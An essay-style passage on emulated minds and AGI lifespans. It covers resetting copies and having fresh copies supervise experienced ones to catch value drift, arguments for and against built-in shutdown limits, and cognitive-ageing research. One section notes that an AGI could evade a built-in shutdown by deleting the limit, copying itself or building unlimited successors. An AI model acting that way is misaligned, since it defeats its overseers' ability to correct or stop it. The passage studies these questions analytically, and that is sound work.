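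The alternative is to return to the original state for every run and retrain it each time. Age then doesn't build up from one run to the next, but the original falls further behind the world. Suppose the job at first takes three years to learn, each run is capped at ten years, and each decade of progress in the field adds a year of training. The share of each run left for productive work starts at 70%, falls to 35% after 35 years of progress and reaches zero after 70.

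### Experienced minds under the supervision of fresh ones

*AGI and Lock-in* accepts that an institution can't constantly reset everyone and still act competently. Instead, the institution would reset those whose work needs little background and let others run for longer under supervision. For example, a researcher might think about a problem for years, while copies that had spent much less time on it approved each new insight or design. For an important decision, the institution could start several copies of the original mind, give them the evidence in different orders and have them compare their conclusions.

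Supervisors would need a way to tell drift from learning, since a mind that understands more should sometimes change its opinion. The report suggests giving the less experienced copy a short, faithful summary of what the experienced one now wants. If the less experienced copy is confident that these wishes break a rule she never wanted broken, the institution has reason to suspect drift. Another warning sign is that copies reach different conclusions when they hear the same arguments in a different order.

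Review by a fresh copy would work best where she can recognise a disaster without understanding all the reasoning behind it. For example, she could stop an experienced engineer from disabling a safety system. She would find it much harder to tell whether a researcher's new theory of how to control AI was subtly wrong, particularly if understanding the theory took ten years. She would have to learn for almost as long as the researcher had, and her values would have almost as much time to drift.

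An institution determined to prevent all drift could go further and avoid whatever arguments its copies disagreed about. In the extreme case, it would halt progress in philosophy. This would also prevent the institution from discovering any mistakes in its original values.

The report is mainly about newly designed AI, which it says will probably be easier to keep loyal than emulations. People's goals are partly about themselves, so two copies of one person might come into conflict as each pursues her own happiness. The report also says that frequent resetting and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds. Prior consent only partly resolves these problems. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is not a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it, or when one unusually compliant person can be copied into a huge exploited underclass.

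### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* (October 2011), objecting first that relying on brief copies of one central mind would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that stay in different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into a single mind. The emulation with the best average performance across all jobs may be much worse at each job than that job's best specialist.

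Shulman's trained states offer a partial solution, because an operator could keep one state for surgeons and another for engineers. But the two would have different histories, and Hanson doubts that anyone could easily separate a mind's values from the rest of it. If values change as skills do, finding and removing the differences between specialists could take a lot of work. He also thinks that making people more loyal would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly, because evolution has long fitted human minds for life in loyal teams.

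Hanson also objects that people can coordinate without sharing values. Property rights, contracts and trade have long allowed strangers to use resources efficiently, and he thinks they could provide most of the gains that Shulman expects from superorganisms. Emulations could even agree, before a copy was made, that it would start with certain resources and that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. This would favour people who could accept such terms peacefully, but Hanson considers that a much weaker demand than devotion to a superorganism. He expects groups of workers who are all copies of one highly trained emulation, and grants that they would find it somewhat easier to work together, but he sees no reason for such groups to grow to the size of a civilisation.

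For the wider economy, Hanson has the better argument, because most employers need skill more than identical loyalties. His reply is weaker for the posts that most concerned Shulman. Property and contracts depend on enforcement. A customer can take a supplier to court for breaking a contract, but there may be no court left if the police force changes sides. A society could let most of its workers run for decades and still use short runs for police and inspectors, whose jobs require less innovation.

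Hanson returned to the cost of resets in 2021, arguing in *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* that it protects against tyranny. He argued that replacing a working population with copies from generations earlier would be "crazy expensive", because the old copies would know how to work only in a world that no longer existed. A regime that did this would lose to competitors that didn't. Karnofsky replied in the comments that a regime could reduce the cost by resetting people's minds while preserving useful information, such as research results. The regime would then avoid repeating the research, but it would still have to train the fresh copies to use the results.

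Hanson acknowledges an exception for a world government with no competitors, or a region so easy to defend that competitors hardly matter. Such a regime could survive despite being inefficient. Shulman hoped that his joint inspection teams could eventually unite many rival powers under a single global authority and so end destructive competition between them. If they succeeded, they would also remove the competition that Hanson relies on to make permanent tyranny unsustainable.

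## The case against a built-in lifespan

Hanson and Shulman ask how old emulations would harm other people, through lower output or lost trust. The case against a limit starts with the harm to the emulation itself. The fullest statement of that case is about a slightly different kind of mind. In *Synthesizing Methuselah*, the bioethicist Richard Gibson (2023) asks whether designers should give a built-in death to an artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a conscious artificial mind with the same moral worth as a person. It would not age, though an accident or a lack of electricity could still kill it.

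Designers might want to limit an AGI's lifespan because its needs would otherwise never end. If cutting off its electricity would be as wrong as letting a person starve, people would owe it electricity for as long as it lived. An instruction in its core code could end that obligation by shutting it down irreversibly after a set time or number of tasks. Gibson considers four questions: whether this would wrongly cause a death, whether endless life would be harmful anyway, whether lifespans could fairly differ, and whether immortal AGIs might rule forever. He concludes that a limit would be prudent but that this does not justify imposing one, because the best reasons for it serve humans and not the AGI.

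He excludes uploads because an upload is meant to continue an existing person, and he is interested in new minds. That difference makes some of his arguments stronger for emulations and leaves others unsupported.

### Causing a death

Gibson compares building mortality into an AGI to altering an embryo's genes so that the person lives for 40 years instead of 80. He thinks the wrong to the AGI is worse, because the human would have died eventually anyway, while the AGI's life would otherwise have no limit.

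In practice, even an ageless life has a finite expected length. In *Intimations of Immortality*, the philosopher John Harris (2002) reports Steven Austad's calculation that people who kept the death rate of today's 11-year-olds throughout life would live about 1,200 years on average. That is roughly a 1 in 1,200 chance of death each year. A cap at 200 years would cut the average to about 184, removing 85% of the expected life, compared with half in the embryo example. Gibson's objection therefore doesn't depend on the loss being infinite.

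How much a cap harms an emulation depends on what she would otherwise have had. Thomas Nagel's essay *Death* holds that death is bad because it deprives a person of the goods of life, according to a summary from Oxford University Press. A 200-year-old emulation with savings might lose a thousand years to a cap, while one who was about to lose her job and couldn't pay for her hardware might lose a week, unless her society would have supported her.

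Gibson also has to deal with Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, which is that a choice can hardly harm someone who would not have existed without it. If the mortal AGI and the immortal one would be two different minds, building the mortal one deprives nobody. Gibson assumes that adding a shutdown instruction only changes a trait of a single mind, much as changing the colour of its display would. He wouldn't need this assumption for emulations. The scanned person existed before anyone wrote the rule, and if the emulation continues that person's life, the cap shortens it.

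If each copy is a new person, however, the problem returns. An employer who ends a copy's life after a one-year job could not easily defend this by saying that the copy would never have lived without the one-year limit. Parents who agreed to have a child only on condition that it died at 40 would still have no right to kill it at 40. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, consider a similar excuse from a fictional company that mistreats its emulation, Emma, and then points out that her life is good overall. They answer with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example that nobody can justify stealing $1,000 from a colleague by having once supported her pay rise.

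### Whether a long life would become unbearable

A cap on lifespan might benefit an emulation if very long lives go bad. The psychiatrist Viktor Frankl argued that people who lived forever could postpone everything and so would have no reason to act now. Gibson replies that nobody has to build an AGI that procrastinates or gets bored, and that an AGI might even delete its memory of an experience to enjoy it again. These replies don't apply to an emulation, who would procrastinate and get bored exactly as her original did. But Gibson also argues that an ageless person still has deadlines, because resources run out and mortal friends die, and this applies to emulations too.

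Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument about boredom in 1973. He discussed Elina Makropulos, a woman in a play who has used a potion to remain 42 for 300 years and no longer wants to live. Williams thought that people go on living for the sake of "categorical desires", such as raising a child or finishing a book. Hunger doesn't count, because wanting food gives no reason to be alive tomorrow. A fixed character can support only so many categorical desires, and Elina has used hers up. If her character changed enough to produce new ones, it is unclear why the woman who first drank the potion should look forward to a life spent pursuing them.

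On Williams's account, the fixed character that would keep an emulation trustworthy for a thousand years would also eventually make her life intolerable.

Philosophers have attacked both halves of the dilemma. John Martin Fischer argued in 1994 that many pleasures are repeatable if suitably spaced, according to a summary by Against Professional Philosophy (2020). People who have heard enough music in one week still return to it later. In *Immortality and Boredom* (2014), Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin also distinguish desires about one's own experiences from desires about other people, such as wanting a child to enjoy an ice cream. Desires about other people seem harder to exhaust, because new people keep arriving. Nagel thought an immortal life might consist of an endless series of quests and discoveries, and pointed to the many ways of living humans have already invented. Harris adds that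 Williams considered only what a 42-year-old could do in 1973, whereas immortals would keep finding new things for 42-year-olds to do.

One reply to the objection about changing desires, described in *Is Immortality Desirable?* (1000-Word Philosophy, 2020), is that desires already change this much in ordinary lives. A toddler has good reason to grow up, even though the adult will care about things the toddler would never consider.

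Nobody can test these claims, because nobody has lived to 342. Gorman argues that some people with unusual psychologies might enjoy living forever, but that no one has good reason to bet on being one of them. This middle position fits the evidence better than either extreme. The bet is less frightening for an emulation because, as Gibson and Harris both point out, an ageless person who has had enough of life can end it. Boredom is therefore a reason to let people end or pause their lives, but not to end everyone's life at 200, when some would have tired of it at 150 and others would still be enjoying it.

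An emulation could use that exit only if she controlled her own files. An operator who owned her saved states could refuse to stop her, or could restart her later.

### Making room for new people

A better argument for a limit is based on the interests of people other than the old person. Harris thinks societies need fresh people and fresh ideas. If generations replaced one another too slowly, he writes, the fairest course might be to contemplate "generational cleansing". A society would decide together how long it was reasonable to live, help as many people as possible to reach that age, and then make sure they died. In *Immortal ethics*, a later version of the argument, Harris (2004) notes that he chose the term for its unpleasant associations.

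Harris raises the idea but finds it very hard to defend. Persuading people to accept suicide or euthanasia would conflict with any commitment to the sanctity of life. Doctors could instead switch off ageing in an embryo and programme it to return after, say, 1,000 years, but Harris regards this as direct killing, like giving someone a slow-acting poison. A runtime cap that deletes an emulation when its time is up would be the software equivalent.

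The usual defence of such a limit is the "fair innings" argument, that a person who has had a reasonable share of life, or a complete life, has no claim to more. Harris points out that people have used this argument to ration medical care, but never to justify killing. The argument also depends on there being a point at which a life is complete. Nelson Mandela had already lived 70 years when he left prison, but he had not yet completed the work for which many people most admire him. Harris thinks most people see their lives as more like a hamlet that grows into a town and then a city, with districts constantly being rebuilt.

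The argument has an extra weakness for emulations, because removing an old person helps only if someone new takes her place. An employer who deletes a 300-year-old engineer and restarts her from a copy saved at age 40 gains flexibility, but society gets no new person. A cap would serve Harris's purpose only if the hardware or the job went to somebody else, and the employer could free the job just by retiring the engineer.

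Harris also discusses gentler ways to make room, including a large tax on life extension and limits on how many children the long-lived may have. For emulations, the equivalent of a limit on children would be a limit on copying. This would still restrict emulations, but it would cap their number without limiting how long each one lives.

### Unequal lifespans

Gibson sees problems with every policy, including a limit for only some AGIs. If none die, their numbers could outgrow the supply of electricity and materials. If all must die, someone has to choose the date. He suggests this could amount to genocide, though he concedes that AGIs might not count as a group under the 1948 Genocide Convention. If only some die, the rest have a greater advantage than any human now has over another, and who dies might depend on what customers were willing to pay.

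Shulman's proposal for short-lived police in a society of longer-lived civilians is the third of these policies. Copying makes the inequality unusually stark. Two emulations could wake on Monday with identical memories, and one could be deleted that evening while the other lived for centuries, though neither had done anything to deserve a different fate.

Harris answers some complaints of this kind. If one twin has a curable cancer and the other an incurable one, no one thinks doctors should let both die for the sake of equality. He would therefore extend whatever lives can be extended and try to share the treatment justly. But nobody chose the incurable cancer in his example. An operator who deletes one copy and keeps the other, despite having enough hardware for both, can't blame scarcity, so Gibson's complaint still applies to limits that someone imposes deliberately.

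### Rulers who never die

Gibson thinks mortality would be prudent mainly because of the danger Karnofsky described, of rulers who need not die. He concedes that the safeguard could fail, because an AGI might delete its built-in limit, copy itself shortly before the deadline or build successors without a limit. The safeguard would also remove benevolent rulers, not just cruel ones.

An emulation could evade the limit in the same ways, and copying would be routine for her. More importantly, people can be protected from a ruler without killing her, as countries do when they limit presidents' terms. If someone could enforce it, a limit on holding power would bring most of the safety while harming the person far less. The main advantage of a shutdown instruction is that it might work when courts and elections had failed.

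Most emulations would never rule anything, which further weakens the case for deleting them as a precaution. Bradley and Saad compare such deletion to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could cause a catastrophe if misused. They add that a company can hardly claim self-defence against a danger it knowingly created.

Gibson ends by asking only whether mortality is in the AGI's own interest. That test is too strict for limits in general, because societies restrict people for the benefit of others, as when a health authority quarantines a traveller who would rather go home. But the traveller is eventually released, which is why it matters whether an emulation who reaches her limit is deleted or only slowed down.

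### Slowing down instead of ending

Gibson takes from Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky the principle that it makes no moral difference what a mind is made of. Their essay, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, also proposes that where the duration of an experience matters morally, its subjective duration is what counts. For slow retirement, this means that a subjective hour of pleasure is worth the same to an emulation whether it takes four seconds or six weeks of outside time.

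Slowing an emulation down therefore doesn't by itself shorten her subjective life, as long as she still gets all the experience she would have had. But at a thousandth of human speed, 40 more years of experience would take 40,000 calendar years, longer than any human institution has lasted. In Hanson's forecast, a retiree at that speed might get about nine hours of experience before the era of emulations ended.

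Running more slowly exposes an emulation to more outside danger per subjective year. Suppose there is a 1% chance each calendar year that war, bankruptcy or theft destroys the machines. A retiree at human speed has a 99% chance of surviving her next subjective year. At a thousandth of that speed, that year takes 1,000 calendar years, and her chance of surviving it is about 1 in 23,000. She would feel well throughout, but on Nagel's view her destruction would still be a misfortune, because a misfortune doesn't have to be experienced.

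She would also lose her friends. If her closest friend is still working at 1,000 times human speed, he will live for 114 years during her first subjective hour of retirement. They could retire together, as Hanson expects whole teams to do, but they would still lose everyone who stayed at the faster speed.

Even a well-matched group would see the world change around it. Mitchell-Yellin's *Reflections on Meaning and Immortality* argues that change in what the world has to offer is the most serious threat to meaning in an endless life, more so than boredom or the satisfaction of one's desires. A retiree running at a thousandth of human speed would experience a calendar century of such change in 36 subjective days. If she cares about a city, a language or a line of research, it may be unrecognisable before she has settled in. Retirees who mainly value one another and their virtual surroundings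 would suffer much less.

Slowness also takes away her influence, including over her own treatment. If the owner of her hardware proposed to halve her speed again, a month's notice would give her less than an hour of subjective time to object.

Slow retirement still has one great moral advantage over deletion, because a later generation that decides the limit was unjust can speed the retirees up. But this advantage shrinks as the speed falls. A mind that experiences one second every few centuries is in much the same position as a stored file, and its welfare depends almost entirely on a promise. A fair promise would therefore guarantee a certain amount of experience. An employer who offered "indefinite" retirement at a millionth of human speed might be giving the retiree only an afternoon of experience, whereas 40 subjective years at human speed would be most of a second life.

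### Agreeing in advance

Shulman answers the charge of killing by pointing to the consent each emulation gives before the operator saves her state. But it is doubtful how far one version of a person can bind another. Harris discusses what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called the right to an open future, which protects the choices a child will want to make as an adult. Feinberg drew on a 1944 US Supreme Court ruling that parents may be free to make martyrs of themselves but not of children too young to decide. Agreeing to a cap on her copies' lifespans falls somewhere between deciding for herself and deciding for a child. A copy deleted after a day is almost exactly the woman who agreed, but one deleted after a century has lived most of her life since then and may regard that woman as a distant ancestor.

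People also tend to be poor judges of what they would give up by agreeing to a limit. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson found in *The End of History Illusion* (2013) that people expected to change less over the next ten years than people ten years older reported having changed over the previous ten. The comparison relies partly on memory and covers only a decade, but if people misjudge how much they will change in a decade, they can't give well-informed consent for the person they will be in a hundred years.

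Bradley and Saad's fictional Emma shows what can go wrong when a company manages an emulation's consent. Emma starts as a blend of thousands of brain scans, and the company shapes her values over millions of subjective years. In the story, her performance falls drastically after about a hundred years without a reset, so the company keeps rolling her back. Bradley and Saad argue that she could not have consented to the process that formed her, that the company deceives her too thoroughly for her consent to be informed, and that agreeing at one stage does not guarantee she would agree at the next. An adult volunteer avoids the first problem because she can decide before the scan, and an honest operator can avoid the second. The third applies to any emulation that runs long enough to change.

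Consent is therefore most convincing for very short runs, where the copy has had little time to diverge from the person who consented. But before the scan, she agreed that a copy would be deleted while another version of her perhaps went on. Once she knows that she is the copy, she may change her mind, even within a few hours.

An operator could choose to emulate people who would not mind a built-in lifespan. Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza imagine a conscious spacecraft that longs to plunge into the Sun for the sake of science and dies happy. Bradley and Saad reply that such a mind should be free to reflect on its values and change them, and that sending it into the Sun could then become wrong. A volunteer's wishes are at least her own rather than an engineer's design, but she should have the same freedom to reconsider them.

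If people can refuse a lifespan cap when the deadline arrives, the cap is only an offer. Harris makes a similar point about a scheme to send immortals into dangerous jobs once they had passed a normal lifespan. He finds it hard to see how anyone could acceptably enforce the condition, even if the immortals had accepted it in exchange for immortality. Agreeing in advance to leave a job and slow down is much easier to defend, because employment contracts already end on fixed dates and a retiree who regrets the agreement is still alive to argue for a better one.

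### Whether changed values are a harm at all

The safety argument assumes that a mind whose values drift has gone wrong. Hanson rejects this assumption in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*. He argues that people should accept digital minds changing their cultures and values in roughly the same ways, and to roughly the same degree, as humans would have if digital minds had never existed, even if digital minds change faster.

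One of Hanson's reasons is that human culture is drifting anyway, and he thinks digital minds might correct it. Their wages would fall to subsistence level, so groups with harmful norms would succumb to poverty, disease and war, as groups did several centuries ago. Humans who feared "misalignment" might prevent this by controlling digital minds so tightly that they could not form their own cultures. Hanson considers that a neglected drawback of AI safety efforts. A reader of the essay asked whether a virtual world couldn't easily prevent such hardships, especially disease. If it could, much of the selection that Hanson relies on would disappear.

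His main claim doesn't need that mechanism. People today don't think they have a right to stop their great-grandchildren from disagreeing with them, and it is hard to see why minds in software should have less freedom. Harris makes a similar point about a single long life. He imagines a Methuselah who becomes three successive selves, A, B and C, where C remembers nothing of A. A can still reasonably want to become B, who will want to become C, just as people care about their grandchildren even though they are different people.

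Comparing emulations with what humans would have done is difficult, though, because human societies change their values partly through people dying and others growing up in their place. A society of emulations who never died and rarely admitted newcomers could change much less than humans would have, or in a different direction, and it is unclear how to judge such a society by Hanson's standard. Fast emulations could also go through a century of ordinary moral change in little more than a month, which would leave biological humans hardly any time to renegotiate a treaty or amend a law.

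Neither problem makes it wrong for an emulation to change her mind. If a police officer spends a century thinking about the laws she enforces and comes to reject them, she may even be right. The government hired her for her earlier convictions, so it has a reason to take her off the force, but it can do that without ending her life or making her give up her new opinions.

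## Does experience alone make a mind rigid?

Old emulations might lose the ability to learn new things, which is a separate worry from whether their values would change. Older people find unfamiliar work harder to learn, but this could be due to their accumulated experience, the deterioration of their brains, or both. An emulation would also gain experience, but its makers could leave cell death, inflammation and disease out of the model. If deterioration is the only cause, an emulation of someone scanned at 40 could stay as flexible as a 40-year-old for centuries. A runtime cap would help keep workers competent only if learning itself makes a mind rigid.

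### Hanson's argument from systems that adapt

Hanson's forecast of retirement depends on the hypothesis that experience alone makes a mind rigid. He argues that systems that adapt to one set of conditions become more fragile and harder to adapt to the next, and he sees this in brains, software, product designs, species and single cells. A company that has adapted for decades can't be restored by replacing worn parts, as an old car can, because the changes are spread across many parts that depend on one another.

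Hanson's *Why Does Software Rot?* explains the process by dividing a system into content and architecture. Content is whatever people can easily add or change without disturbing the rest, and architecture is everything else, though the boundary is gradual. As a system accumulates content that fits its architecture, the architecture becomes harder to change. For example, an accountant can learn a new tax rate in a minute, but if her country abolished annual accounts, she would have to revise an assumption behind thousands of her habits. The longer she had worked, the more of those habits she would have.

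Hanson has also described an exception. Generalist species seem to stay adaptable after a very large number of adaptations, although specialised species die out more easily. If every species lost flexibility as it adapted, life as a whole would have been getting less adaptable for billions of years, and the survivors would all descend from species that had waited, unchanged, in a few stable habitats, which doesn't match the history of life. Hanson doubts that a remedy needing few resources has evolved, because individual animals would then have it too, and they still age. He thinks it more likely that preventing decay takes a lot of resources and that the lineages that didn't devote enough to it died out.

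The exception may be of little help to a long-lived emulation. A species stays flexible by replacing its members, much as an employer does by swapping a 300-year-old worker for a younger copy.

### Lemire's reply from software

The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disputed the whole hypothesis in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015). His main counterexample was the operating system Linux, which Linus Torvalds originally wrote to run on one type of personal computer. By 2015, over 14,000 programmers had contributed to its more than 20 million lines of code. It ran much of the internet and formed the basis of Android phones, and Lemire judged it thousands of times more flexible than the original. The web server Apache, whose name is a pun on "a patched server", has a similar history. Lemire argued that if updates made software inflexible, every new company would have to write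 its own database and web server.

Lemire attributes this success largely to modularity, the division of a program into parts with separate jobs. If a phone's sound fails, the fault is probably in the few thousand lines of code that control the sound chip, so a programmer can ignore the millions of others. He thinks brains are similar, since a stroke may take away someone's sight but not their ability to walk, or the reverse. He also denies that a larger memory must slow a mind down. People rely on rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything they know, and what remains of the flute lessons he took nearly forty years earlier probably doesn't slow down anything else he does.

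Lemire attributes human rigidity to physical damage and to economics, because people who can already make a living have less to gain from new skills. The damage need not affect an artificial mind, and the economic cause might weaken too, since a worker who didn't age would have centuries in which to profit from retraining. Lemire expects older artificial intelligences to be better at most things than younger ones.

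Hanson replied almost a year later that Lemire's examples had grown large because their core architecture had not changed. An architecture that suits a stable problem can last a long time, because any competitor would have to start from scratch. When the environment requires a different architecture, people usually have to start again. Hanson thinks this is why some companies were replacing Oracle's database software. Lemire had attributed many fresh starts to young programmers finding it more fun to write code than to read it, but Hanson thinks fresh starts are far too common for that to explain them.

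Hanson's reply is hard to test because he can explain either a system's survival or its replacement by how well its architecture suited the problem. Lemire had asked for a way to measure "software age", to check whether heavily revised programs such as Linux age faster than neglected ones, but Hanson did not propose a measure.

One reader of the exchange also pointed out that an architecture can fail either because later additions spoiled it or because it was never flexible enough for the world it ended up in. The reader's example of the second case was the programming language C, which is awkward for some modern purposes because its designers did not plan for them. Experience causes the failure only in the first case. If a 300-year-old accountant fails because no human brain can cope with her new surroundings, restarting her from a younger saved state won't help.

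Lemire's example has its own weakness as a guide to emulations, which would have to maintain themselves. Linux stays flexible because thousands of people read, test and reorganise it, and newcomers replace those who leave. It shows that a complicated system can last if people maintain it well, but in Hanson's scenario nobody can yet do this for a mind.

### What declines as people age

Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, accumulated knowledge and skill. *When does age-related cognitive decline begin?* (Salthouse, 2009) reports the results of 12 tests of reasoning, spatial ability, memory and speed given to 2,350 people aged 18 to 60. On every test, scores peaked between ages 22 and 27, then fell steadily. On speed and spatial ability, 60-year-olds scored about one standard deviation below 18-year-olds, so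 the average 60-year-old scored below roughly 84% of 18-year-olds. The gap in reasoning and memory was between 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations. Vocabulary and general knowledge, by contrast, consistently rise until at least 60.

These figures compare different people on one occasion. Salthouse also retested 729 of his participants after an average of two and a half years. Their reasoning and spatial scores had typically risen by 0.08 standard deviations, whereas the comparison between age groups implied a fall of 0.05. He attributed the difference to practice, since people do better on a test they have taken before, and a practice benefit of 0.13 would account for it. When he retested 139 people after about a week, too soon for ageing to matter, most of their scores rose by much more than the expected decline.

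K. Warner Schaie rejected this explanation. He had spent decades on a study that has tested members of a large health plan in the Pacific Northwest since 1956 (Schaie, Willis and Caskie, *The Seattle Longitudinal Study*). In *Salthouse again reifies the “cross-sectional fallacy”* (2009), he argued that differences between age groups equal the effects of ageing only if the environment never changes and every generation performs equally well at the same age. He knew of no data that met those conditions. He also thought that retests within two weeks mix practice effects with people's ordinary day-to-day fluctuations.

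Recent work supports Salthouse on when decline begins. *Timing of cognitive decline onset and life-course trajectories* (2026) pooled studies that followed 14,389 adults in China, the United States and the Czech Republic for an average of about eight years. People who were 31 to 40 at the start declined by 1.2 points on a 100-point scale, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 2.1, and decline became much faster after 60. Differences between generations can't explain this early loss, because the studies tracked the same people over time, and practice at the tests would hide a decline. But the early loss is small.

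A single age of decline is also misleading, because abilities peak at different ages. *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?* (Hartshorne and Germine, 2015) combined results from 48,537 online participants with published norms for standard intelligence and memory tests. The table gives some of its peak ages, as reported in Pacific Standard's *At What Age Does Your Brain Peak?*, along with Salthouse's and a result from *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (2025), which analyzed the latest version of the most widely used adult intelligence test.

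| Ability | Age at peak | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
| Matching symbols to numbers at speed | 19 or 20 | Pacific Standard |
| Reasoning, spatial ability, memory and speed (12 tests) | 22 to 27 | Salthouse |
| Working memory | mid-20s to mid-30s | Pacific Standard |
| Verbal comprehension | 45 to 54 | *Cognitive Aging Revisited* |
| Reading emotions from people's eyes | 48 | Pacific Standard |
| Vocabulary | no clear peak | Pacific Standard |

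This mixture fits Hanson's observation that people are most productive at about 40 to 50, long after the age when they think fastest. Petrova (2026), in *When do humans reach their psychological peak?*, combined mental abilities with personality traits and similarly put the overall peak in late midlife.

An employer couldn't use any of these figures to predict how a 340-year-old would perform. Scores in Salthouse's data fell by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations with each year of age before 60. If experience caused that loss and it continued at the same rate, 300 more years would lower an emulation's scores by six to nine standard deviations, far below those of any healthy adult today. If deteriorating tissue caused it, the emulation's scores would not fall.

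Several findings suggest that biology causes at least part of the decline. Salthouse notes that brain volume, the insulation around nerve fibres and the binding of the chemical messenger dopamine all decrease from people's twenties onwards. Laboratory animals, from fruit flies to monkeys, also get worse at learning and memory tasks as they age, although they live in nearly constant surroundings and have much less to learn than people.

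*Brain-age in midlife is associated with accelerated biological aging and cognitive decline* comes closer to separating biological aging from experience, because its 857 participants were all 45, so years of experience cannot explain the differences between them. Researchers estimated from scans how old each person's brain looked. People with older-looking brains had declined more on IQ tests since childhood and did worse on tests of speed and memory. However, the association was weak. A brain that looked one standard deviation older went with an extra decline of only 0.07 standard deviations. Experience might still have slowed everyone by a similar amount, which this comparison could not detect.

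### Slowing as the cost of knowing more

Ramscar, Hendrix and colleagues (2014) argue in *The myth of cognitive decline* that healthy older people are not declining at all, and that they do worse on many tests because experience has given them more knowledge to search through. They trained computer models of learning on growing amounts of material. As the models acquired knowledge, their performance changed as people's does across adulthood, although nothing in them had deteriorated. The models also correctly predicted that older people would be more sensitive to small differences between test items.

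A common memory test shows how knowledge could get in the way. Participants learn pairs of words and later must supply the second word when they hear the first. Older people have particular trouble with unrelated pairs, such as "lamp" and "treaty". Ramscar's team told Medical Xpress (2014) that this is because older people have learned which words don't belong together. Young people have less of this knowledge to unlearn. Ramscar said older people's brains "do not get weak" but "simply know more".

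The theory is less reassuring for emulations than for people. An operator can prevent slowing caused by damage by leaving out the damage, but if knowledge is the cause, an emulation would keep slowing for as long as she kept learning. Ramscar's argument against human decline is therefore some of the best support for Hanson's view.

How much she would slow depends on how the brain searches its memory, and the simulations cannot settle how that would work in a mind centuries old. If recall meant checking every item, a person who knew ten times as much would take ten times as long to recall a fact. If it worked like finding a name in a sorted list by repeatedly halving it, finding one fact among 60,000 would take about 16 steps, and finding one among 600,000 would take about 19, only a fifth more. Lemire makes the same general point about search engines, which would be unusable if they slowed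 in proportion to the size of the web.

An operator could compensate for this sort of slowing by running the emulation a fifth faster, which would cost about a fifth more. If wages were as close to hardware costs as Hanson expects, she might still lose her job unless her knowledge was worth more than the extra expense. But she would be slow rather than rigid, because she could still learn the new work and give up the old.

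Ramscar's theory probably does not explain all of human ageing. On its own, it does not explain why 45-year-olds with older-looking brains have declined more than others their age. It could still explain part of the slowing, which would be enough to matter to a mind that kept learning for centuries.

### Failing to give up an old rule

Psychologists have tried to measure rigidity directly, as something more than slowness. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, people sort cards by colour, shape or number and have to work out the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". After a run of correct answers, the rule changes without warning. Someone who keeps sorting by the old rule makes a perseverative error. A 2004 meta-analysis of the test by Matthew Rhodes found that older adults did worse on average and made more of these errors.

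Older people may make mistakes for other reasons, though. Caso and Cooper (2021), in *Executive Functions in Aging*, gave this test and a similar one to 25 younger and 25 older adults. The older group made more errors on both, mainly because they lost track of the current rule or failed to work out the new one. This looks more like a problem with memory or reasoning than an attachment to old habits. The study was small, so it qualifies Rhodes's result but doesn't overturn it.

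Schaie developed his own test of rigidity in the 1950s, partly to find out whether rigid people lose their intellectual abilities sooner. One part uses three lists of words. Participants give opposites for the first list and words of similar meaning for the second, and then have to switch between the two tasks on the third. The Seattle Longitudinal Study's *Measures of cognitive style* gives one of the scores as:

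100 × correct answers on the mixed list / average correct answers on the two plain lists

Someone who gets 40 right on each plain list and 30 on the mixed one scores 75. Dividing by the plain-list results helps distinguish difficulty in switching from a poor vocabulary or slow writing. Other parts of the test measure speed and attitudes, such as how much people dislike changes to their routine.

In Schaie's data, much of the apparent increase in rigidity with age was a difference between generations. People born later tended to be more flexible than earlier generations had been at the same age, so testing young and old people in the same year exaggerated the effect of growing older. This is encouraging for emulations, because running a copy for a long time does not change when the original person was born. It also suggests that upbringing and education affect flexibility, in which case the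 choice of whom to scan might matter as much as how long the emulation runs.

An emulation's flexibility is harder to fix than its speed. Psychologists long believed that slower processing caused most of the decline in fluid abilities. Hülür, Ram and colleagues, in *Cognitive Aging in the Seattle Longitudinal Study*, note that studies which follow people over time find a weaker link between the two, and that early evidence suggests flexibility also plays a part. An operator can speed up an emulation by paying for more hardware, but that would not make the emulation better at noticing that a rule had changed.

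All these tests use rules participants learned a few minutes earlier, whereas Hanson is concerned with habits a worker has built on for a century. Someone might switch easily from sorting by colour to sorting by shape and still be unable to abandon the theory she based her career on.

### Rigid minds and entrenched positions

Science provides a better test of the effect of long-held ideas. The physicist Max Planck said that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by the economists Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, examined the fields of eminent life scientists who died prematurely. After one of these scientists died, her collaborators published less in the field, while people who had never worked with her published markedly more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately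 likely to be highly cited.

In a working paper covering 452 scientists, Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders' articles rose by 8.6% on average after a scientist's death. According to another version of the paper, these scientists died at the peak of their abilities, so mental decline is an unlikely explanation, and the rise doesn't prove that old scientists cannot change their minds. The researchers conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a living leader. They also found that newcomers need access to money, acceptance by the field's existing members and a way into its ideas, and that they enter more readily where the remaining scientists are less hostile.

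The study did not test how stars think, so they might have blocked new ideas because they were rigid. A reader of Hanson's essay suggested another explanation, which is that an established scientist knows mostly about the old theory and so has a lot to lose if a new one replaces it. This explanation does not depend on power, and it could apply even to a flexible and entirely rational person.

If an emulation's mind has become rigid, her employer can restart her from an earlier saved state. Restarting her wouldn't help if outsiders are reluctant to challenge her because of her position, since the younger copy would inherit her reputation and her control of grants. A limit on how long anyone leads a laboratory would address that problem, even if she kept working there for another century.

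Copying could make entrenchment worse even if no one grew old. If a hundred copies of one successful biologist ran a hundred laboratories, they might favour the same ideas from their first day, and each death or retirement would free at most one post.

### Artificial networks that stop learning

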